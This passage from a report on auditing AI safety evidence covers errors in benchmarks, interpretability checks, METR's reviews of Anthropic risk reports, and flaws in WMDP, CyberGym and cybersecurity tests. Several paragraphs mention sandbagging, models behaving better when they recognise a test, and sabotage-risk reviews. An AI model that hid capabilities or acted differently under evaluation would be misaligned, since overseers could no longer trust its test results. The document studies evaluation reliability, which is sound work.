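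Companies can also misuse an audit's authority. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed its software was "100% accurate" across demographic groups, as measured by a civil-liberties organization's method. The claim didn't address the ethical and legal objections to how the company had collected its photographs. A benchmark that passes an outside audit could give its users similar false confidence if the auditors checked only the answer key.

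### How other safety artifacts compare

| Artifact | Can outsiders see all of it? | Can they check one part alone? | Is there a shared standard? | Who gains from a correction? | Can one number express it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes, if published | Usually | Often, but less for safety items | Developers whose models lose points | Yes |
| Interpretability result | Yes, if the model and code are open | Often, by rerunning an experiment | Rarely, because nobody knows the right explanation | Builders of other methods | Sometimes |
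| System card | The text, but rarely the test records | Individual scores | For scores, but less for judgments | Customers, rivals and regulators | For individual scores |
| Risk report or safety case | Often only a redacted version | Sometimes, but claims depend on one another | Partly | Mainly regulators and the public | Rarely |
| Alignment-training paper | The text, and sometimes the code, data and model | Rarely, because the result comes from a whole training run | Depends on the test used | Researchers who build on the method | Yes, if someone repeats the training |

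Benchmarks are the easiest safety work for outsiders to check overall, but an interpretability result on an open model comes close. An alignment-training paper that releases its code and data could be as transparent as a benchmark and still cost far more to check.

### Corrections of interpretability results

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing these maps by replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. If it stays the same, the map can't reflect what the model learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods such as Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this check because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters.

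*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then showed that the check itself needed correcting, because its result depends on the images and the task. The researchers made images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in these images and passed, so the check no longer gave a reason to prefer either. The researchers also pointed out that nobody knows what the "correct" saliency map is. An expert can use a virology textbook to correct MMLU's answer about Ebola, but no comparable reference exists for saliency maps.

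Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, approximate a model's internal activity **x** as a sum Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ. Each direction **d**ⱼ should stand for a recognizable feature, such as legal terminology, and only a few of the strengths *z*ⱼ are above zero. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well the sum reproduces **x** and by several tests of whether the features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good results on these tests show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

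They first used artificial data, so they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, a design called BatchTopK accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the features, while another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

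Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some of the autoencoders, they fixed certain components at random values or kept them close to random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as the normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for matching single features to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

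Some versions were less random than others. In one, each direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, it could have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so this version could learn a good deal. The results undermine the usual scores as evidence that an autoencoder works, but they don't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

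The team needed nobody's permission because it used open models, a public collection of web text and an open-source software library. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics chip. Training three designs at five settings, each in a normal and three handicapped versions, would take 60 runs, or about 720 hours, for a single layer of one model. A university group could afford that, but it costs far more than checking a benchmark question about a noble gas.

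Developers have also trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, whose weights are not public. Outsiders can argue that the same scores would be weak evidence for these models too, but they can't repeat the experiment on them.

### Corrections of risk reports and safety cases

Some of Anthropic's risk reports are effectively safety cases, since each is an evidence-based argument that a model poses little risk. METR has reviewed several of them, and in one review it corrected an error as clear-cut as a wrong answer key in a benchmark.

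In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomy that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed it met the threshold.

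METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was inaccurate. Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered, so the correct summary was that 15 employees considered the threshold unlikely to be met and one had not given a usable answer. Information about the five was public in the model's system card, but METR learned about the missing answer from private correspondence with Anthropic.

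METR also criticized the survey's design. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so all 15 could have put the chance at 40% and their answers would still have counted as evidence of low risk. The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected result. An outsider could not have made these criticisms from the published report alone, because they depended on seeing the questions.

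METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. A reviewer can reject the evidence in a risk report and still accept its conclusion, so it is less clear what counts as an error there than in an answer key, where a wrong answer is wrong whatever else is true. This also makes it easier for a developer to treat a serious criticism as a matter of presentation.

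The review took nine weeks, from March 6 to May 8. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that assumed Anthropic would correct the count.

Access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, although its team didn't endorse every concern. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on whether Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and let it see the redacted passages, so METR could also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting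 claims weak. For example, the model might behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make good behavior in tests less informative.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight.

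### Access and independence

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare 13 audit schemes, including those for nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. They look at how an audit's target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditors are, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards they follow, and what happens after the audit. Most of this is already settled for people who download a benchmark, because they choose the target, have no client, hold the data and can publish without approval. They lack professional standards, so readers have to check how reliable each audit is.

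METR had to negotiate its access and its freedom to publish, but it avoided one common conflict of interest. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid by a central fund rather than by the firms they inspected.

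METR still depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) questioned whether it could act as a check on the company. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from an internal audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards. METR's reviews fit only part of this description, since it took no payment and published criticisms. But a company's right of veto makes it debatable whether a review is fully independent, even if the company never uses it.

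Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They don't accept trade secrecy as a sufficient excuse, because every established audit scheme they studied gives auditors some access to confidential information. Companies can also give access without handing over their models. When the American standards agency NIST tests face recognition, companies run their systems through a special interface that protects the underlying models. If a law required similar access to the evidence behind risk reports, outsiders might find many more errors in them. Outsiders therefore check datasets more than risk reports partly because of the current rules, which could change.

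### What outsiders can check from public documents

Reviewers can also divide prose into items. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which describe how each company will manage severe risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines how much risk it will accept, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

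This work shares several advantages with benchmark audits. Anyone can read the frameworks, dispute a single score or repeat the overall percentage. But the scores can't be checked against a textbook answer, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment. They also assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Outsiders can show from the text that a promise is vague, but they need evidence from inside the company to show that the company broke it.

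Outsiders can check parts of a system card in the same way. System cards often contain benchmark scores, which outsiders can try to reproduce if they can use the model and run the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety did this with developers' published scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Other statements, such as a summary of what employees think of a model, give outsiders no test to rerun.

Claims that an alignment training method makes models behave better can be expensive to check, even with full access. The result usually depends on an entire training run, so it can't be checked piece by piece like the questions in a quiz. An outsider who can't afford to repeat the training may instead examine the benchmark used to measure the result. If that benchmark has wrong answer keys or a weak grader, the training result is in doubt too, but people will probably remember the discovery as a dataset error. This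 part of the comparison is based on what a check would require, so it is weaker than the parts based on actual corrections.

### Whether datasets just have more errors

Outsiders could find more errors in datasets than in other safety work because datasets contain more errors. A benchmark may have thousands of items, and HLE's builders used a filter that questions with wrong answer keys were more likely to pass. The number of errors found is roughly the number that exist, times the share of them that outsiders check, times the share of those checked that they recognize as errors, so a high count can come from any of the three.

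Suppose a benchmark has 50 errors among 1,000 items. If outsiders check 40% of the errors and recognize three-quarters of those, they find 15. Now suppose a risk report has 20 main claims, of which five are faulty. If outsiders have the evidence to check only a tenth of the faulty claims and recognize errors at the same rate, they find fewer than one on average (5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.375). The report appears more accurate, even though its error rate is 25% and the benchmark's is 5%.

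METR's work suggests that the lack of known errors in a risk report is weak evidence that it has few. METR's original review of a single section of the February report raised nine issues, five of which METR considered significant. Most of the criticisms of the survey depended on documents the public couldn't see. But nine issues in a chain of reasoning can't be compared directly with nine wrong answer keys, and METR's reviews cover a small number of reports from one company.

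Another possibility is that people find plenty of errors in other safety work but can't count them as easily. Witkin's criticism of the time-horizon benchmark concerns a serious flaw but wouldn't add to a count of faulty items. Readers may likewise notice many weak arguments in a safety case without anyone counting them. This probably explains some of the difference. It doesn't explain the survey error, which was easy to count (one answer in 16) but couldn't be found without private information.

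Deciding between these explanations would require error-finding rates for several kinds of artifact, measured the same way. Wang and colleagues compare fault rates across nine fields, but only in benchmarks. METR's reviews and the survey by Raji and colleagues don't supply such rates either. The claim that outsiders find errors more readily in datasets is therefore an inference from cases and from the access each check needed. An experiment could test it by planting the same number of errors in a benchmark, an interpretability paper and a risk report, then giving similar groups of outsiders equal time to look for them. Running it once with public materials and once with full internal access would show how much of the difference comes from access.

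### Whether audits follow fame

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) observe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers tend to give special status to a few influential benchmarks. Auditors are likely to choose the same ones. Comparing MMLU with an ordinary interpretability paper may therefore show the effect of fame more than any difference between datasets and papers, and an obscure dataset may get no more outside checking than an obscure paper.

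Other fields have a similar problem when they rely on complaints to decide what to inspect. Raji and colleagues note in *Outsider Oversight* that residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to report problems with their streets, so complaints are a poor guide to where the problems are. Still, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. Reports of benchmark errors are probably also good evidence about the benchmarks they cover, but a lack of reports doesn't show that other benchmarks are sound.

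Even a well-known, open benchmark can go years without an audit. MMLU appeared as a preprint in 2020, but Gema and colleagues' systematic re-annotation came only in 2024, after MMLU had become one of the field's standard tests. The delay fits the premise about who gains from a correction, because MMLU's errors mattered little until models could answer most of the error-free questions. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also came after progress on that benchmark had slowed.

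Automated auditing should make whether a benchmark gets checked depend less on how well known it is, because checking another one takes little extra work once the software exists. Wang and colleagues used an agent to audit 168 benchmarks, far more than the few that usually attract attention. The agent still needed the benchmarks' files, so this approach helps only with datasets that are already public.

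A recent case helps distinguish the effect of fame from that of access. On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The findings received wide news coverage and concerned one of the most closely watched questions in AI.

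Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepted they made it "harder for others to check METR's work". Many people wanted to check it but couldn't rerun the analysis themselves, which later researchers had been able to do with the saliency-map test.

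## Errors found in public tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers use both confidential evidence and public benchmarks to judge how dangerous their models are. People have audited several of the public benchmarks in much the same way as MMLU and SWE-bench.

### How public benchmarks enter risk decisions

Companies' safety frameworks are meant to link precautions to measurements. Ideally, according to Stelling and colleagues, safeguards must reach a set level when a measurable proxy for risk reaches its own threshold. Some laws now refer to these frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If the proxy is a benchmark score, errors in the benchmark could affect whether a company has to act.

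In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy, the ability to act on its own, so it ran the review that produced SWE-bench Verified. The faults removed by the review had made GPT-4o look less capable of autonomous work, and therefore safer, than it was. The software used to run a model could affect its score even more. GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, depending on the program that ran it.

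Meta used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark when deciding whether to release Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model. WMDP's multiple-choice questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that is harmless in itself but related to knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM's scores with those of three models that anyone could already download.

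| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

Meta ran other public tests and several private ones. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking-competition challenges, CWM solved 10 and the other models solved 7 to 11. Meta concluded that CWM posed a "moderate" risk and was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from existing models, so it released the model for anyone to download.

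xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also cites WMDP as an example of how the company builds outside standards into its tests. An earlier version, the *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), gave the biology questions a provisional threshold of "e.g. 65%", with the actual number to be set later.

Other developers have used public tests too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer tested a model for biological and chemical risks with WMDP and two other public benchmarks, and another reported scores on Cybench and CyberGym as well as on private challenges. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench among the most common biology tests. FutureHouse, which audited HLE, built LAB-Bench.

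### Guessing the answers in WMDP

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A question about baking shows how this can happen. It might ask why bakers add yeast to dough and offer the options "for color", "for salt", "for shine" and "because it ferments sugars and releases gas, which makes the dough rise". The writer needed the extra words to make the last option correct, but they also let a test-taker pick it by length alone.

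The team then showed three models the options without the questions, and the models still chose the recorded answer 50 to 55% of the time. Memorization can't easily explain this, because the best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

All three models answered 405 of the questions (31.8%) correctly without seeing them. If their correct answers had been independent of one another, all three would have been right on only about 180. The models must have been responding to many of the same cues.

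O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions to make a stricter set of 868. They needed it to test whether removing text about risky biology from a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of the subject. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without this filtering.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
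| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The ordinary model's score falls by almost 10 points on the stricter set. Guessable questions therefore make a model look more knowledgeable and more dangerous than it is.

But the stricter set probably leaves out some questions that do test knowledge. Filtering the training data lowered scores on the 405 guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, which would not have happened if the models had needed only the length of the options to answer them. Someone who knows a subject can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Dropping the 405 questions also makes the test harder.

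Guessable questions could also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because a model that knows no biology can still get some of them right by choosing the longest option. The evidence for this is mixed. The weaker filter removed 42% of the ordinary model's advantage over random guessing on the full set and 51% on the stricter set. The stronger filter removed almost equal shares, 46% and 47%.

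O'Brien and colleagues built a second set of 1,076 questions to stop models from comparing options. The prompt contains only the question, and the grader checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, after correcting for length. The team left out 197 questions that make sense only with all the options visible, such as those with "all of the above". On this set, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

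One of the team's failed experiments also suggests that WMDP scores can rise without a gain in knowledge. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make them false, then added the false versions to the training data of their filtered models. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting cues in the test.

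The evidence for the cybersecurity part of WMDP is weaker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and then checked whether further training could bring it back. They suspected that some of the recovered score came from guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy recovered (52%) and in 1 of the other 7 (14%). With only 28 questions, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

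Guessable questions matter most when a company compares a score with a fixed threshold. A model would need to know 53% of the answers to reach xAI's example threshold of 65% if it guessed the rest at random. If it instead chose the longest option for the rest, and this worked 46% of the time, it would need to know only 35%.

Guessable questions are less of a problem for Meta's comparison between models. If all four models had answered all 405 guessable questions correctly, CWM would have scored about 68% on the other 868 and Llama 4 Maverick about 80%, so the gap between them would have grown from 8 points to 12. CWM would still have looked less knowledgeable than the models already available. A comparison like Meta's could mislead if the older models had memorized the test and the new one had not, because the older models' inflated scores would make the new model look safer.

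### Which flaw a model has found in CyberGym

CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws. Its 1,507 tasks are all based on flaws that programmers have since fixed in open-source software. In the standard setting, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The agent passes if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

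This rule doesn't establish which flaw caused the crash. If programmers repaired two flaws between the old version and the fixed one, an input that triggers either one will pass. If the repair was incomplete, an input that triggers the right flaw may crash both versions and so fail.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) audits all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. Ding and Wu took the flaw behind each task's original crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the program matched it. They labeled 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent.

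| Inconsistency | Tasks | Likely effect in the standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| The "fixed" version still contains part of the flaw | 178 | Rejects some correct inputs |
| The description also fits another flaw, which was never fixed | 27 | Rejects some reasonable inputs |
| The description and patch both concern a different flaw | 110 | Sends the agent after the wrong flaw |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | Can mislead the agent |
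| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | None, because neither the agent nor the grader uses it |

CyberGym's builders had reported and repaired 18 incomplete patches themselves. The audit suggests that they missed many more.

A language model produced most of these labels by examining each task twice. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. Two reviewers then independently checked 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the labels, and Ding and Wu changed two labels from inconsistent to consistent. The reviewers found no missed problems in a sample of 40 tasks that the model had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to 7.5%, or about 85 tasks. Ding and Wu describe their 338 labels as audit outcomes rather than an independently certified count.

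### Two corrections in opposite directions

Ding and Wu also had an agent running on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, attempt every task once. It passed 1,286, or 85.3%. They then checked whether the input in each passing attempt had triggered the intended flaw. In 89 cases it had triggered a different one, and in 10 there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Without those 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%.

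The stricter rule corrects only for undeserved passes. The inconsistent tasks also lowered the agent's score, since it passed 69% of them and 90% of the others. Ding and Wu's counts give four possible scores.

| Scoring rule | All 1,507 tasks | Only the 1,169 tasks with no inconsistency found |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's verdict | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| The intended flaw is also required | 78.8% | 86.3% |

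With both corrections, the score is only one point higher than the original, so the drop to 78.8% can't be treated as the total effect of CyberGym's faults. This doesn't prove that the errors cancel out, because the inconsistent tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

The audit checked every final input that crashed the old version, an advantage over audits that examine only passes or only failures. Of the 149 inputs that the grader rejected for crashing both versions, 20 had triggered the intended flaw. Even if all 20 deserved to pass, the score would be only 80.1%. The audit couldn't measure how many points the agent lost because wrong descriptions misled it. When the description and patch concerned a different flaw, the agent failed to crash the old version 16% of the time, compared with 5% on tasks with no inconsistency found.

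The verdicts on individual inputs are less certain than the task labels. A program accepted 782 passes because the crash resembled the original one, and a language model judged nearly all the rest. Nobody has independently checked these verdicts, which cover one run of one model.

An undeserved pass on CyberGym also doesn't necessarily exaggerate how dangerous a model is. In one task, based on a program called HarfBuzz, the agent was supposed to trigger a flaw in one part of the code but triggered a different one elsewhere. It failed to reproduce the reported flaw, but the second flaw was real, and finding a flaw without a description may be at least as worrying as reproducing one from a description. The 78.8% figure is the better measure of whether the agent can reproduce a particular flaw from a report, but 85.3% may better reflect whether it can find any usable flaw.

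EVMbench tests AI agents on security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). In March 2026 OpenZeppelin, a company that audits such contracts, reported that at least four of the benchmark's high-severity entries were invalid and that models had probably seen some of the material in training. An agent would lose points for correctly ignoring an invalid flaw, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Memorized answers would have the opposite effect. OpenZeppelin had an interest in the result because it sells some of the same work that these agents do.

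### Faults in the scoring of cybersecurity questions

Multiple-choice and short-answer tests of security knowledge have some of the largest scoring errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audits eight such benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all. The audit tested ten models and found 15 recurring kinds of fault, most of them in how the benchmarks prompt models and score answers. The questions cover both defensive work and knowledge an attacker could use.

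The most striking fault was in RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight. Its software stops a model as soon as it starts a new line. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so the software cut it off before it could answer and recorded an empty reply. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. Anyone relying on the original score would have concluded that Qwen3.6 had almost no knowledge of cybersecurity.

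Effects this large were unusual. Changing the method for extracting answers from replies changed the affected models' scores by a median of 1.3 points, though the largest change was 79.7. Scores based on a model's written reply differed from scores based on the probabilities it assigned to the options by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. Most models would get roughly the right score from either method, but a few would look harmless because the software couldn't read their answers.

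A score near zero should make an evaluator suspicious, especially if similar models do well, but a smaller drop in score is harder to notice. Meta found that CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave badly formatted answers to its chemical and biological questions, so it used a language model to extract the answers before scoring them. It couldn't correct for a problem on Cybench, where gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the challenge. Meta thought this might help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. Such responses score the same as failed attempts, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the ability.

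Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong answer keys. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models' answers differed from the key, and an automated checker with access to web search examined 998 of them. It judged 238 keys wrong and 653 correct, and left the rest unresolved. The 238 questions are 24% of those checked, which measures the precision of the flags, and about 0.5% of all the questions in the audit. The true error rate could be higher than 0.5%, because the search would have missed any error that most models shared.

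Errors in an answer key usually make a capable model look less dangerous. It is harder to predict how those errors, or the scoring rules, will affect a comparison between models. When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with the same settings wherever possible, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. In two pairs of similar tasks from different benchmarks, the paired tasks ranked the models quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. Much of the disagreement came from scoring conventions, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit. A company could therefore reach a different conclusion about which of two models knows more about security by choosing a different benchmark.

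### Whether these tests are worse or only harder to write

The audits don't show that dangerous-capability tests have more errors than ordinary benchmarks of the same kind. CyberGym's error rate of 22.4% is lower than the roughly 30% that OpenAI reported for SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks reuse old software repairs, and both have a problem that isn't specific to security, which is that the task description often doesn't match what the grader checks.

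The shortcuts in WMDP aren't unusual. Models that saw only its answer options scored about twice as well as random guessing. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier had a similar advantage over guessing on SNLI, which tests understanding of everyday sentences.

Two figures from the earlier audits are not strong evidence for the opposite view, though they seem to support it. MMLU's many virology errors probably came from faulty extraction, not from the subject. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, but most of those flags are unconfirmed, and many safety benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities.

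Tests of dangerous capabilities are probably harder to write well than mathematics benchmarks, which can directly pose the problems their builders care about. A responsible test of biological risk often has to use a substitute. For one of Meta's private tests, experts wrote laboratory procedures for 15 low-risk organisms that they chose because they resemble dangerous ones. Even if the answer key were perfect, success with these organisms might not predict success with the dangerous ones. The audits of answer keys and graders would not detect that problem.

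Checking the answers is also hard because few people are qualified to do it, and those who are often disagree with the key. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The low score could mean that the test is hard, as intended, since many questions depend on practical experience that nobody has written down, or it could mean that many answers in the key are wrong. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the text-only questions, almost twice the experts' score. It would be unlikely to match the key that often if most of the answers were wrong, unless it shared the question-writers' errors.

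Whether errors are found may depend more on incentives than on the difficulty of the subject. When a test of dangerous capabilities unfairly fails a model, the developer has little reason to complain, because the failure makes the model look safer and may spare the developer from adding safeguards. Developers do sometimes look for such errors anyway, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. But a high score on SWE-bench was also good publicity, as it is on CyberGym. Developers have less reason to look for errors in WMDP, because few would advertise a high score on it.

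## What the audits imply for dangerous-capability tests that are kept secret

Outsiders could find the faults in WMDP and CyberGym because anyone can download those tests. Companies also use private tests to judge how dangerous their models are, and outsiders usually see only the scores and a short description. The audits of public benchmarks give some idea of how many errors the private ones contain. But test builders have good reasons for keeping items private, and a fix that ignores those reasons could do more harm than the errors.

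### Why builders keep test items private

A good question about a dangerous activity often has an answer that would help someone carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether AI could help people misuse biology and concludes that practical know-how and physical laboratory work remain substantial barriers. In a randomized study of 153 people, for example, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virus-related laboratory tasks.

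The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and many of its answers come from experience that nobody had written down. Publishing the answers would gather that experience in one place, so the builders keep the questions private and publish the scores and a description of how they wrote the test. A private test can also include direct questions about dangerous knowledge, whereas WMDP, which is public, has to use a harmless substitute.

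Hazardous items could also help someone undo a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers restored a modest ability with such viruses by training the model further on data from 110 of them. Training a language model on a set of expert questions and answers might similarly restore dangerous knowledge that its developer had removed, although a few hundred items may be too few.

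Publishing a test also makes it easier to game. If a model trains on the answers by accident, its score rises and the company gets a false alarm. A developer that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could train its model to fail the published questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Stelling and colleagues also mention sandbagging, in which an AI system conceals a dangerous capability. This would be easier for a model that had seen the test and could recognize it, and its low score would look the same as that of a model without the capability.

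Private items also let an evaluator check whether a model has memorized the others. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mostly private mathematics benchmark, and can see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch keeps some of the solutions to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign of memorization.

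### From public errors to secret ones

The argument that secret tests contain serious undetected errors has four premises:

1. Carefully built public tests have proved faulty in several to tens of percent of their items.
2. Builders of secret tests are not clearly better at catching their own errors.
3. Secrecy removes most of the outsiders who might catch them.
4. Decisions about risk compare a score with a threshold, so errors do not cancel out as they may in a ranking.

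Audits of public tests have found error rates of about 6% in MMLU, between 15 and 29% in HLE, 22% in CyberGym and roughly 30% in SWE-Bench Pro. Auditors may have chosen benchmarks that already looked suspicious, which would make these rates unrepresentative. But Wang and colleagues ran their agent on 168 benchmarks and found major issues in about a quarter of the tasks, or about a fifth after allowing for false alarms.

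A secret test would need a far lower error rate to have a good chance of containing no errors. If each of 200 items has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are sound is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). With a 5% chance, it is less than 1 in 20,000. Most large secret tests therefore almost certainly contain at least one error. The number of errors and whether they could change a decision matter more than whether a test has any.

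Keeping a test secret reduces the number of people who can check it. FutureHouse, the experts who checked MMLU for Gema and colleagues, and the users who reported broken tasks in Terminal-Bench all started from files that anyone could download. Some people can still read a private test, including its builder, hired experts and sometimes the companies whose models are being tested, but those companies gain little by reporting errors that make their models look safe.

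The premise about builders is less obvious. Someone who knows that no outsider will check a test might take more care over it, and a company with a large budget can hire better experts than the students who collected MMLU's questions. FrontierMath is a good case for checking this premise because it had expert authors, expert reviewers and very few public items.

### How Epoch AI found FrontierMath's errors

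Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can almost never guess the right answer or match a wrong answer key by luck. Nearly every serious error in the benchmark therefore lowers scores.

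Epoch's own account of how many problems were faulty changed as follows.

| Date | What Epoch reported | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Estimate of problems with errors | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Error rate that Epoch assumed to be conservative | 10% |
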